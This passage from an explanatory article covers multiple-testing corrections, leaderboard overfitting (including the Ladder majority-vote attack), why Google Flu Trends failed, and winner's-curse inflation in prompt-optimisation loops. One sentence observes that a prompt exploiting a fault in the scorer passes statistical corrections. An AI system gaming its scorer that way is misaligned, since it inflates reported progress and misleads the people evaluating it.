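| 8 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 23 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Combinations of two or three candidates passed the 10% threshold, but larger ones did not. The fit of 0.92 was therefore no better than chance, even though the selection method had decided how many candidates to keep by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data. A fit can fall below the chance level because the selection method doesn't try every combination, while the chance figures approximate the best fit among all combinations.

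### Simulating the threshold

The chance figures in the table come from a simulation called the multiplier bootstrap. It keeps the real candidates, gives each observation a random normal number, and records how well the best combination of candidates fits those numbers. Repeating this many times shows how good a fit chance alone can produce. For single candidates, the simulation amounts to uploading random normal targets to Google Correlate. It doesn't require an estimate of the effective number of candidates, because using the real candidates preserves the overlap among them.

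The simulation still assumes independent observations, so it would not work for random walks. Shuffling the target's weeks, another common way to generate a null distribution, fails for the same reason. It preserves the extreme values but destroys the drift. In *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, Zhu and Xie (2026) used distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and also detects curved relationships. It averaged 0.51 between independent random walks of 50 steps and 0.50 between those of 5,000. They proved that the probability of a shuffling test wrongly rejecting independence approaches 1 as the walks get longer.

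The chance threshold depends on how many candidates a search covers, how much they overlap, how strongly each observation depends on the last, and how heavy the tails are. Formulas exist for special cases, but real searches usually need a simulation that runs the whole search on random targets resembling the real target.

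## What do corrections for multiple comparisons guarantee?

Once researchers know how strong a match can arise by chance, they can use a multiplicity correction to decide which candidates to accept. Some corrections limit the chance of making any false discovery, while others limit the share of discoveries that are false. All of them cause researchers to miss some real findings.

Suppose a search covers 1,000 candidate queries, and 20 of them really do predict the target. Tested on its own at the 5% level, each of the 20 has an 80% chance of detection. Without any correction, the search will produce on average

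980 × 0.05 = 49 false hits and 20 × 0.80 = 16 true hits

About three-quarters of the hits are false.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the 980 worthless candidates have at most a 980 × 0.00005 = 4.9% chance of producing any false hit. Statisticians call this chance the *familywise error rate*. This limit holds however much the candidates overlap.

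The correction also removes most of the true hits. A real candidate with an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level has a test statistic that averages about 2.8 standard errors from zero. A two-sided p-value of 0.00005 requires about 4.1. Only about one real candidate in ten will reach that by chance, so Bonferroni finds about 2 of the 20.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a slightly less strict rule with the same guarantee. The rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/1,000, the second with 0.05/999, the third with 0.05/998, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and accepts every candidate before that one.

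The guarantee holds because the rule can accept at most 20 real candidates before it first accepts a worthless one. At that point at least 980 candidates remain, so the limit is at most 0.05/980. The chance that any of the 980 worthless candidates has a p-value that small is at most 5%.

Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's method uniformly better than Bonferroni's. In this example the two methods are almost the same, because even after 20 hits Holm's limit has only risen from 0.00005 to 0.000051. Holm's method helps more when a large share of the candidates are real.

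### Benjamini-Hochberg

A researcher who plans to follow up every hit may not mind a few false ones. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed limiting the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of hits that are false. The share is defined as zero when a search has no hits.

To keep the false discovery rate at 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/1,000. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, then accepts the k candidates with the smallest p-values. With a p-value cut-off of t, the 1,000 candidates would produce at most about 1,000t false hits on average. Setting t to k × 0.05/1,000 makes this 0.05k, or 5% of the k hits.

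Suppose one search gives the five smallest p-values below, and no later candidate meets its limit:

| Rank | p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00005000 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | 0.00004 | 0.00005005 | 0.00010 |
| 3 | 0.00017 | 0.00005010 | 0.00015 |
| 4 | 0.00019 | 0.00005015 | 0.00020 |
| 5 | 0.00060 | 0.00005020 | 0.00025 |

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections each accept two candidates, while Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four. The candidate with the third-smallest p-value misses its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but it is still accepted because the candidate with the fourth-smallest p-value meets its threshold.

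If the tests are independent, Benjamini-Hochberg will find about 4 of the 20 real candidates on average, along with about 0.2 false ones. Its advantage over Bonferroni is larger when the evidence is stronger. If all 20 real candidates had tiny p-values, its cut-off would rise to about 0.001, 20 times Bonferroni's.

The false discovery rate is the average share of hits that are false over many searches. At a rate of 5%, a search with four hits will usually have no false ones and occasionally one or more. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that if no candidate is real, every hit is false, so the false discovery rate equals the familywise error rate.

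Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. A later variant, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, allows any dependence but divides every limit by about 7.5 when there are 1,000 candidates, which makes the first seven limits stricter than Bonferroni's. Knockoffs, which are artificial candidates made to resemble the real ones, offer another way to control the false discovery rate.

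### Simulating the best score

Bonferroni's threshold is stricter than necessary when candidates overlap. Suppose the 1,000 candidates form 100 groups of ten exact copies. Only 100 of the tests are distinct, so a threshold of about 0.0005 would be enough to hold the familywise error rate to the intended 5%. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00005 holds it to about 0.5%, and the researcher finds about 2 of the 20 real candidates instead of about 5.

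In practice nobody knows how the candidates group together. The Westfall-Young method gets around this with a simulation:

1. Shuffle the target's values among the observations, leaving the candidates' data untouched.
2. Test all 1,000 candidates against the shuffled target and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 1,000.
4. Use as the threshold the value that only 5% of the recorded p-values fall below.

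Shuffling breaks any link with the target but keeps the links between candidates, so the threshold allows for their overlap.

*Asymptotic Optimality of the Westfall-Young Permutation Procedure for Multiple Testing Under Dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, this threshold converges to the most generous single threshold that would still control the familywise error rate. The proof assumes that real effects are rare and that the candidates fall into independent groups that are not too large. In the paper's simulations, with ten real effects among 100 to 10,000 strongly correlated candidates, the Westfall-Young method had 20% to 250% more power than Holm's.

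The method assumes that shuffling would make no difference if every candidate were worthless, which is false for series that drift. Its full guarantee also requires subset pivotality, which means that the p-values of the worthless candidates have the same joint distribution whether or not other candidates are real. This condition holds if each p-value depends only on the target and one candidate.

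White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, adapted the idea to forecasting, where observations close in time may be related. White's test asks whether the best of many forecasting models really beats a benchmark. For model k, let f_k be its average advantage over the benchmark across n periods. The test statistic is the best score in the search:

V = max over k of √n × f_k

To find out how large V could get by chance, the Reality Check builds an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real one. It uses the same periods for every model, which preserves the overlap between models, and calculates each model's new average advantage, f_k*. It then computes

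V* = max over k of √n × (f_k* − f_k)

Subtracting f_k removes the advantage each model had in the real data, so V* reflects luck alone. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which V* is larger than V.

White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, between June 1991 and May 1994. The candidates were 3,654 models, one for each combination of three of 29 trading indicators. The best model predicted the market's direction correctly on 54.7% of days, compared with 50.8% for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when tested as if it were the only model, and 0.204 with the Reality Check.

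A Bonferroni correction would have multiplied 0.0036 by 3,654, giving the maximum p-value of 1. Only about 63 independent tests are needed to raise the p-value from 0.0036 to 0.204, so that was the effective number of candidates. White found that the p-value rose slowly, and sometimes not at all, as more models were added to the search, because their forecasts were highly correlated.

The Reality Check needs a record of every model in the search, including the failures. If other people have already searched the same data, the record must include their models too. The test also assumes that the process behind the data is stable and that the dependence between periods weakens as they get further apart in time.

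### Data splitting

A researcher who has lost count of the candidates can still split the data, use one part to select a candidate, and test that candidate once on the held-out part. Because the held-out data had no influence on the choice, an ordinary test at the 5% level is valid even if the search covered billions of candidates or relied on unrecorded hunches.

But splitting leaves less data for each stage. In the worked example, using half the data reduces the average test statistic of a real candidate from 2.8 to about 2.0. If the researcher screens all 1,000 candidates on one half at the 5% level, about 10 real and 49 worthless ones will pass. Testing these 59 on the other half with a Bonferroni correction will confirm about one real candidate, compared with two if the researcher skips the split and applies Bonferroni to all the data.

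The guarantee for one final test also holds only the first time the held-out set is used. A researcher who looks at the result, revises the winning candidate and tests it again on the same data is now searching the held-out set too.

### Adaptive search

A search is *adaptive* if earlier results influence which candidates it tries next, as in GEPA's search over prompts. The candidates in an adaptive search are hard to count, because different results could have led to different candidates.

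If a researcher fixes k classifiers in advance and measures each one's accuracy on n held-out items, the probability that any measurement is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × e^(−2ε²n)

For 1,000 classifiers and an error of 5 percentage points, about 2,100 items are enough to keep this probability below 5%. The formula doesn't apply when the choice of classifier depends on scores from the same items.

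*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine-learning competitions that shows why. Participants in these competitions submit predicted labels for a set of test items, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. An attacker submits many sets of random yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each item. Each set kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not, and the vote adds up these slight advantages.

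With 4,000 hidden labels, the best of 1,000 random submissions will appear to be about 52.6% accurate. A majority vote among the half that beat 50% will appear to be about 61% accurate, but it would still be right only half the time on fresh items. The majority vote is the only submission that depends on earlier scores. With k submissions and n labels, its false gain grows as √(k/n), while the false gain from picking the best of k fixed submissions grows only as √(ln k / n).

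Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that a researcher can make the same mistake in good faith. They generated a training set and a held-out set, each with 10,000 items, 10,000 random variables and random labels. Their simulated researcher kept the variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. It scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also have used the same data to choose the variables and test the classifier.

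### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a program, Thresholdout, that stands between the researcher and the held-out data. The researcher can study the training set freely but can learn about the held-out set only by asking the program for the average of some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It calculates the average on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, adding some random noise to the comparison.
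2. If the difference is below the threshold, it reports the training average.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, it reports the held-out average plus noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A researcher whose results hold up therefore learns very little about the held-out data. The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single item, a property called differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of questions that use up the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a serious restriction and proposes a different procedure for confirming hypotheses.

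In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout correctly showed that the classifier was no better than chance, give or take its threshold of 4 percentage points. When Dwork and colleagues weakly linked 20 of the variables to the labels, the researcher could still use Thresholdout to build a good classifier.

The formal guarantee requires far more data than this. For 1,000 questions, an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 7 million held-out items, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these values for direct use and chose less strict settings for their experiments. The experiments show that the method can work with 10,000 items, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

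### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed a simpler mechanism for leaderboards, called the Ladder. If a submission's error rate is lower than the participant's previous best by at least a set margin, the Ladder announces the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and the participant learns only that the submission did not improve enough.

This works because the announcements contain little information. If everything a participant has learned can be written in b bits, the participant's next submission can be one of at most 2^b candidates, and a correction for 2^b candidates covers them all. With a margin of one percentage point, the score can improve at most about a hundred times, however many submissions there are.

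Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best score is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n labels, and that no method can do better than the order of (ln k / n)^(1/2). In a competition of ordinary size, with 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the upper bound allows an error of more than 20 percentage points.

The Ladder did much better than that in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that automatically sets its margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They adapted the majority-vote attack to work better against this version, but the false gain was still no larger than the best of the random submissions would get by chance.

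They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as the original, with small changes in the top ten. The replay shows that the Ladder did little harm to honest participants, but the attack is a better test of its protection against overfitting, because little overfitting had occurred in that competition.

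The Ladder's drawback is that participants get no score for most submissions and cannot see small improvements, even real ones. Its protection also applies to each account separately. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for participants with several accounts, but the number of labels it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

Both mechanisms address candidates that depend on earlier scores. Anytime-valid tests are for another kind of repeated checking, where someone watches results come in and decides when to stop.

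### Chance and other explanations

| Method | What it controls | What must be known in advance | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false hit | Number of candidates | Valid p-values |
| Holm | Chance of any false hit | Number of candidates | Valid p-values |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Expected share of hits that are false | Number of candidates | Independent tests, or certain kinds of positive dependence |
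| Westfall-Young | Chance of any false hit | Full list of candidates | Shuffling makes no difference under the null; subset pivotality |
| Reality Check | Chance of wrongly concluding that the best model beats the benchmark | Full list of models and a benchmark | A long, stable record in which dependence fades |
| Data splitting | Error rate of the final test | Which data to hold out | Held-out data of the same kind, used once |
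| Reusable holdout | Error in each reported average | Threshold, noise level and budget | Independent items; no other access to the held-out set |
| Ladder | Error in the best score so far | Margin, unless set automatically | Independent items; one account per participant |

These methods guard only against correlations that arise by chance. In the worked example, a "real" candidate is one whose correlation with the target would recur in new data, whatever the reason. Suppose 10 of the 20 real candidates correlate with flu only because both rise in winter. Their p-values would look like those of the other 10. With four times as much data, the average test statistic of a real candidate would double to 5.6, and Bonferroni would find about 19 of the 20, including nine or ten that correlate with flu only because of winter.

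A prompt that exploits a fault in the scorer passes the correction in the same way. The prompt does raise the expected reward, so more data will only push its p-value closer to zero.

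## Was chance what broke Google Flu Trends?

Google Flu Trends estimated flu activity in the United States from Google searches. Google launched it in November 2008 and closed it in 2015, after it had missed one outbreak and greatly exaggerated another. Many of the queries it used followed winter as well as flu, and people's searching changed after Google had built the model. The evidence fits these two explanations better than overfitting. Critics have blamed overfitting because Google compared 50 million queries with a small amount of flu data, so some queries were bound to match by chance.

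### How Google built the model

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the weekly percentage of visits to doctors that are for flu-like illness. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, set out to estimate this percentage before the official reports came out. They took weekly counts of the 50 million most common queries in the country and chose among them automatically:

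1. They tested each query on its own in each of nine regions. They fitted a model to 96 of the 128 weeks of flu-season data from 2003 to 2007, then correlated its estimates with the official figures for the other 32 weeks. By rotating the weeks they left out, they got four correlations per region, or 36 per query.
2. They put the 36 correlations on Fisher's scale, averaged them, and ranked the queries by the result.
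3. They added together the top-ranked queries and varied how many they included. The top 45 gave the best fit to the weeks left out.
4. They fitted one final equation to all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions).

The equation was

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

where P is the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the share of all searches that used one of the 45 queries, logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), and ε is the error. The equation has a single fixed slope, so it works only as long as a given amount of illness goes with the same share of searches.

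The final model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.90 with the official figures in the data used to build it. Ginsberg and colleagues then tested it on 42 later weeks, up to May 2008, that they had not used in any earlier step. The average correlation for those weeks was 0.97, and the lowest for any region was 0.92.

Ginsberg and colleagues did not remove irrelevant queries before the search. They reasoned that top queries unrelated to flu would show the method was invalid. All of the top 45 concerned flu or related illnesses and medicines, but 19 of the next 55 were unrelated to flu, including some about high school basketball. The fit got much worse when they added the 81st query, "oscar nominations".

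### What went wrong

In spring 2009 a new strain of H1N1 flu (swine flu) spread outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the size of each outbreak by adding up the illness above the normal level for the time of year. The Flu Trends total for that spring was 3% of the official total.

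Google introduced a revised model in September 2009, with about 160 queries. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* that its estimates for the first wave of the pandemic correlated at 0.95 with the official data, compared with 0.29 for the original model. But Google had used data from that wave to build the revised model, so this was not a test on fresh data.

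The revised model did fairly well until the winter of 2012–13. In the week of 13 January 2013, it estimated flu-like illness at 10.56% of doctor visits, while the CDC's figure was 4.52%. Olson and colleagues found that it overestimated the size of the epidemic by a factor of 2.68 over the whole season.

Google changed the model again in 2013. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that in the following season the model's estimates were too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and its peak was about 30% above the official one. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) found that the final version, released in 2014, was not a marked improvement.

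### Two accounts of the failure

Lazer's team had already argued in March 2014 that searching 50 million terms to fit 1,152 data points was very likely to turn up terms that matched flu but had no connection with it. They saw the basketball queries as a warning of this and described the original model as partly a detector of winter. They also blamed changes to Google's search engine and Google's decision not to use the CDC's recent figures in its estimates.

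Lazer's team wrote that Google's developers had weeded out seasonal search terms, such as those about basketball, and called this method ad hoc. This part of their diagnosis is doubtful, because Ginsberg and colleagues do not describe removing any terms by hand. In their account, the basketball queries ranked below the 45 that the automatic procedure kept.

Google had a different explanation for 2012–13. In *Google Disease Trends*, Copeland, Romano and colleagues concluded that heavy news coverage had led worried people to search for flu. The system already had a filter for sudden jumps in searches, but interest caused by news usually lasted three to seven days, and the filter did not allow for a surge that lasted all season. They also acknowledged that Google had not updated the model every year, although Cook and colleagues had written in 2011 that it was updated annually.

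### Did the queries match by chance?

A Bonferroni correction for 50 million tests lowers the significance level from 0.05 to one in a billion. If the 1,152 data points were independent, a correlation of about 0.18 would still be significant. They were not independent, because flu activity changes gradually and regions have epidemics at similar times. If they were equivalent to only 100 independent observations, the correlation would have to reach about 0.55.

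The final model's correlation of 0.90 would pass the corrected test even if the data were equivalent to only about 25 independent observations. Combining queries changes this little, because Google tried only sums of the top-ranked queries, which added roughly a hundred candidates to the 50 million. But the data covered just four winters, which may amount to fewer than 25 independent observations. The correction therefore makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

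The 42 held-out weeks are better evidence against chance, since the match persisted in every region. The test used all 45 queries together, so a few could still have been included by chance.

Later results also don't look like those of a model that had matched the data by chance. The national fit remained good until the 2009 outbreak. Olson and colleagues found that the original model explained 91% of the variation in the national figures during the period used to build it, but only 64% afterwards. A drop like this is typical of overfitting, but the later period includes the outbreak.

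In 2012–13, when the errors were largest, the revised model still explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in the official national figures. Its estimates rose and fell with those figures but moved almost twice as far (a slope of 1.91). If the match had been due to chance, the estimates would have stopped following the rises and falls, as well as getting their size wrong.

The search data were also useful in a model that researchers constantly refitted to new flu data. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports that adding the Flu Trends estimates to this model reduced its error on later weeks by between 16% and 52.7%, compared with a model that used past flu levels alone. Queries that matched by chance could not account for this gain, though queries that only tracked the season might account for part of it.

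### Queries that followed the winter

The correlation between searches for high school basketball and flu easily passes a multiplicity correction because it is real, as both are seasonal. The mistake would be to infer from it that basketball searches would also rise during a flu outbreak in May.

Seasonal matches of this kind are very common. Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017), in *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*, used Google Correlate to find the 100 queries that best matched US flu data from June 2004 to March 2009. Only 21 were related to flu. Many of the others were about baseball's spring training, spring break or basketball.

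They then ranked the same 100 queries by their correlation with how far flu was above or below normal for the time of year. To calculate this, they subtracted the average level of flu for each week of the year from the actual level. Of the top 21 queries, 19 were about flu.

The seasonal queries were still useful for prediction. When Hansen and colleagues combined queries with past flu data to estimate flu from 2009 to 2015, their errors were smallest when they chose queries that followed a smooth yearly cycle. The best version used five queries, only three of them about flu. They warn that estimates based on unrelated queries would probably fail if an outbreak departed from the usual seasonal pattern.

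The 2009 outbreak was such a case. The original model was never fitted to weeks outside the flu season, because the CDC did not provide data for them. It contained no basketball queries, but many of its queries were only loosely tied to flu. Cook and colleagues found that complications of flu, such as pneumonia, made up 42% of the model's search volume. Related diseases such as strep throat made up another 16%, and antibiotics 12%. People also search for these things when they have other winter infections.

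During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" kept following the official figures closely. Searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia", which had tracked flu just as well in earlier years, fell well short. One would expect this if those two queries had partly reflected winter illness in general.

Seasonality may not explain the whole error. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different words when they fall ill in summer. They also suggest that people with mild symptoms were quicker to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic, which would have raised the official figures without a matching rise in searches. If so, part of the gap came from a change in how the target was measured.

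### Searches that no longer meant the same thing

Seasonality cannot explain the model's overestimate in 2012–13, because that epidemic came in winter. The slope of 1.91 suggests that a given amount of illness was now accompanied by far more searches than before.

Copeland and colleagues compared several models for the week of 13 January 2013:

| Source of estimate | Doctor visits for flu-like illness |
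|---|---|
| CDC | 4.52% |
| Flu Trends model in service | 10.56% |
| Same model, refitted to data from 2003 to 2012 | 8.21% |
| Elastic net, a method that gives each query its own weight | 5.82% |

Refitting the model to nine years of data removed only about two-fifths of the error. It should have helped more if the main problem had been accidental matches in a short record. The elastic net did much better, which suggests that some queries had become much less reliable than others. The original method added the queries together, so a surge in a few popular ones could distort the total.

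Lazer and colleagues doubted that news coverage caused the overestimates. They thought it unlikely that coverage in 2012–13 exceeded that of the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the 2009 pandemic, when the revised model had done relatively well. Google's chart of news coverage also appeared to leave out both periods. The estimates had been too high since long before the coverage increased, and they were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

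They suspected the search engine instead. Google started suggesting additional search terms in June 2011, and in February 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". According to Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Lazer thought such suggestions could have increased flu searches. The timing fits, but Google was constantly changing its search engine. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) cites a count of 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.

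Google's view has some independent support. *Nowcasting economic and social data* (2014) examined four cases in developed countries where Flu Trends had greatly overestimated flu. It used a statistical model to separate independent searches from those influenced by other people, and linked the overestimates to social influence. News coverage could have this effect, but so could search suggestions based on what other people had typed.

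Outsiders cannot determine whether chance broke Google Flu Trends, because Google never released the full list of queries. Google had a reason to keep the list secret, since searches for one of the queries rose immediately when *The New York Times* mentioned it in 2008. Publishing part of the proxy changed it, even though nobody was trying to manipulate the estimates.

### What another winter could have caught

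Testing a model on held-out weeks from an ordinary winter can catch chance matches. Google ran this test on the 2007–08 season, and the model passed. Cook and colleagues reasonably took the result as a sign that the model did not overfit, but the result did not show that the model would work in other conditions.

An ordinary winter could not have exposed the seasonal queries, because the basketball and flu seasons coincide every year. Google would have needed an outbreak at an unusual time, or a test like that of Hansen and colleagues, which removes the yearly pattern first.

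Data from a winter before 2011 also could not have revealed a later change in how people searched. Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019) give a later example in *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*. They fitted models to five queries about whether flu is contagious, such as "how long are you contagious". The models matched three flu seasons well, then severely overestimated the peaks of the next two. They point out that no comparison with past data can detect a divergence that begins after training.

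The change was already visible in the winter of 2011–12. In the first week of 2012, the Flu Trends estimate was 2.86%, against an official figure of 1.74%. This 64% error came a year before the failure made headlines. It attracted less attention because flu was rare that winter and the gap was only about one percentage point. By contrast, in Kandula and Shaman's figures, the average squared error in 2012–13 was more than ten times that of any other season from 2009 to 2015.

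Google could have corrected much of the error without knowing its cause. The estimates tended to be wrong in the same direction for weeks at a time, so each new CDC report helped predict the next error. For 2013–14, Lazer and colleagues found that a model combining Flu Trends with recent CDC figures, past errors and the time of year had an average error of 0.085 percentage points, compared with 0.211 for Flu Trends alone. The improvement was statistically significant across ten regions, but not nationally, because there were so few weeks of data. A similar correction by Kandula and Shaman reduced the squared error of the 2012–13 estimates by 89% according to their detailed results, or 80% according to their summary.

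Google's own team later took this approach in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (Lampos, Miller and colleagues, 2015), which combined searches with past flu data. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) did the same, and expects its model to recover quickly if the search engine changes. Such corrections require regular measurements of the target, which the CDC provided every week of the flu season.

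## Does keeping the best-scoring change inflate an AI system's score?

Flu forecasters can check their models against new official figures every week. A language model that rewrites its own instructions often has only one small set of questions for both choosing changes and measuring progress. Its score on that set rises faster than its ability. When Hu and Tang ran such systems with 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on held-out questions.

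Their systems began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." Each round had three steps:

1. The model read its current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new versions of the instruction.
2. It answered every question in the selection set with each version.
3. If the best new version scored higher than the current instruction (the *incumbent*), it became the new incumbent.

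This keep-if-better rule is also known as *greedy* acceptance.

### The winner's overstatement

When the candidates are equally good, the winner's lead is entirely due to luck. Rewrites of an instruction usually differ in quality, so part of the lead is real. Hu and Tang's formula separates the real part from the luck.

Let Δ_k be the true gain of candidate k over the incumbent, and let Δ̂_k be its gain on the selection set. Then

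Δ̂_k = Δ_k + c + η_k

Here c is an error that all the candidates share, because they face the same questions and the same incumbent, and η_k is candidate k's own error. The true gains follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The candidates' own errors follow one with mean zero and standard deviation e_η. Two further quantities follow from these:

- σ_w = √(s² + e_η²) is the spread of the measured gains within one round, leaving out the shared error.
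- h_w² = s²/σ_w² is the share of the variance in that spread that reflects real differences.

The shared error moves every candidate up or down together, so it has no effect on which one wins. The best of K candidates has a measured gain about κ_K × σ_w above the average candidate's, where κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16). On average, a fraction h_w² of this lead is real and the rest is luck. The winner's expected overstatement is therefore

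E[Δ̂_win − Δ_win] = (1 − h_w²) × σ_w × κ_K + E[c]

On a fresh selection set the shared error averages zero, and the last term disappears.

Suppose the candidates' true gains have a standard deviation of 6 points, and testing each candidate on 16 questions gives an individual error of 8 points. Then σ_w is 10 points and h_w² is 0.36. With 4 candidates, the winner appears 10.3 points better than the average candidate, of which 3.7 points are real and 6.6 are luck. With 16 candidates, the lead is 17.7 points, of which 6.4 are real and 11.3 are luck. Testing more candidates inflates the winner's score more, but it also finds a better candidate. Using 256 questions would cut the individual error to 2 points and the part of the lead due to luck to 0.7 points for 4 candidates and 1.1 for 16.

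The best-scoring rewrite can still be worse than the version it replaces. In this example, if the average rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points, the best-scoring of the 4 candidates will appear to raise it by 3.3 points but actually lower it by 3.3.

Greedy acceptance adds to the bias because it keeps only candidates with a positive measured gain. Suppose a single rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the measurement is unbiased with a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will look like an improvement about one time in six. In those cases, its measured gain averages 2.6 points, which overstates the true gain by 7.6 points.

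Hu and Tang identify the overstatement as the *optimizer's curse*, which Smith and Winkler described in 2006 work on decision analysis. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. The same effect occurs in animal breeding, where the offspring of the best-performing animals tend to be closer to the average than their parents.

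### Scores in real loops

Hu and Tang first scored every proposed change on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. On TREC, which involves sorting questions into 50 types, at least 75% of first-round rewrites were improvements. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. When 16 questions were used to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its lead over the other candidates was real.

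They then ran a larger study, with a plan written in advance, using small Qwen2.5 models on TREC, Banking77 (sorting messages from bank customers) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They tested four combinations of model and task, with eight 20-round runs of each at every selection-set size. The wrongly answered questions shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

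The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

The formula describes fresh selection sets, so changes accepted in the first round are the proper test of it. There were 72 of these. Hu and Tang predicted their overstatement using estimates of μ and s from earlier runs, and allowed for the fact that only apparent improvements are accepted:

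| Selection questions | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 64 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 256 | 0.1 points | 1.3 points |

The predicted and observed figures agree well on average but not in individual settings. For Banking77 with 16 questions, the prediction was 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9, based on only four accepted changes. Hu and Tang also chose this comparison after the runs had finished.

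Established prompt optimisers have the same problem. Hu and Tang tested GEPA and another optimiser, MIPROv2, which writes a fixed set of instructions, searches among them and, like GEPA, returns the one with the best validation score. The table shows average gains in accuracy over the starting prompt, in percentage points:

| Optimiser and task | Validation gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Validation gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
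|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

These figures show that the validation score is a poor measure of progress when the validation set is small. They don't cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, because its developers reported accuracy on separate test sets.

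A larger validation set made GEPA's scores more accurate but didn't improve its prompts. Every GEPA run in the table was limited to 1,000 scored answers, so with fewer validation questions GEPA could try many more prompts. This made up for the noisier scores it used to choose among them. MIPROv2 searched among nearly the same instructions whatever the size of the validation set, and on TREC it chose better ones with the larger set.

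Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the value the formula predicted. GEPA builds new prompts from earlier ones that did well on the same validation questions, and the formula does not cover that kind of reuse.

### Reusing the selection set

In most loops, the incumbent keeps the score that got it accepted. Suppose it got 75% of the selection questions right but its true accuracy is 65%. A new candidate with a true accuracy of 70% that also scores 70% will appear 5 points worse, so greedy acceptance will reject it. To replace the incumbent, a candidate must be much better or also get a lucky score.

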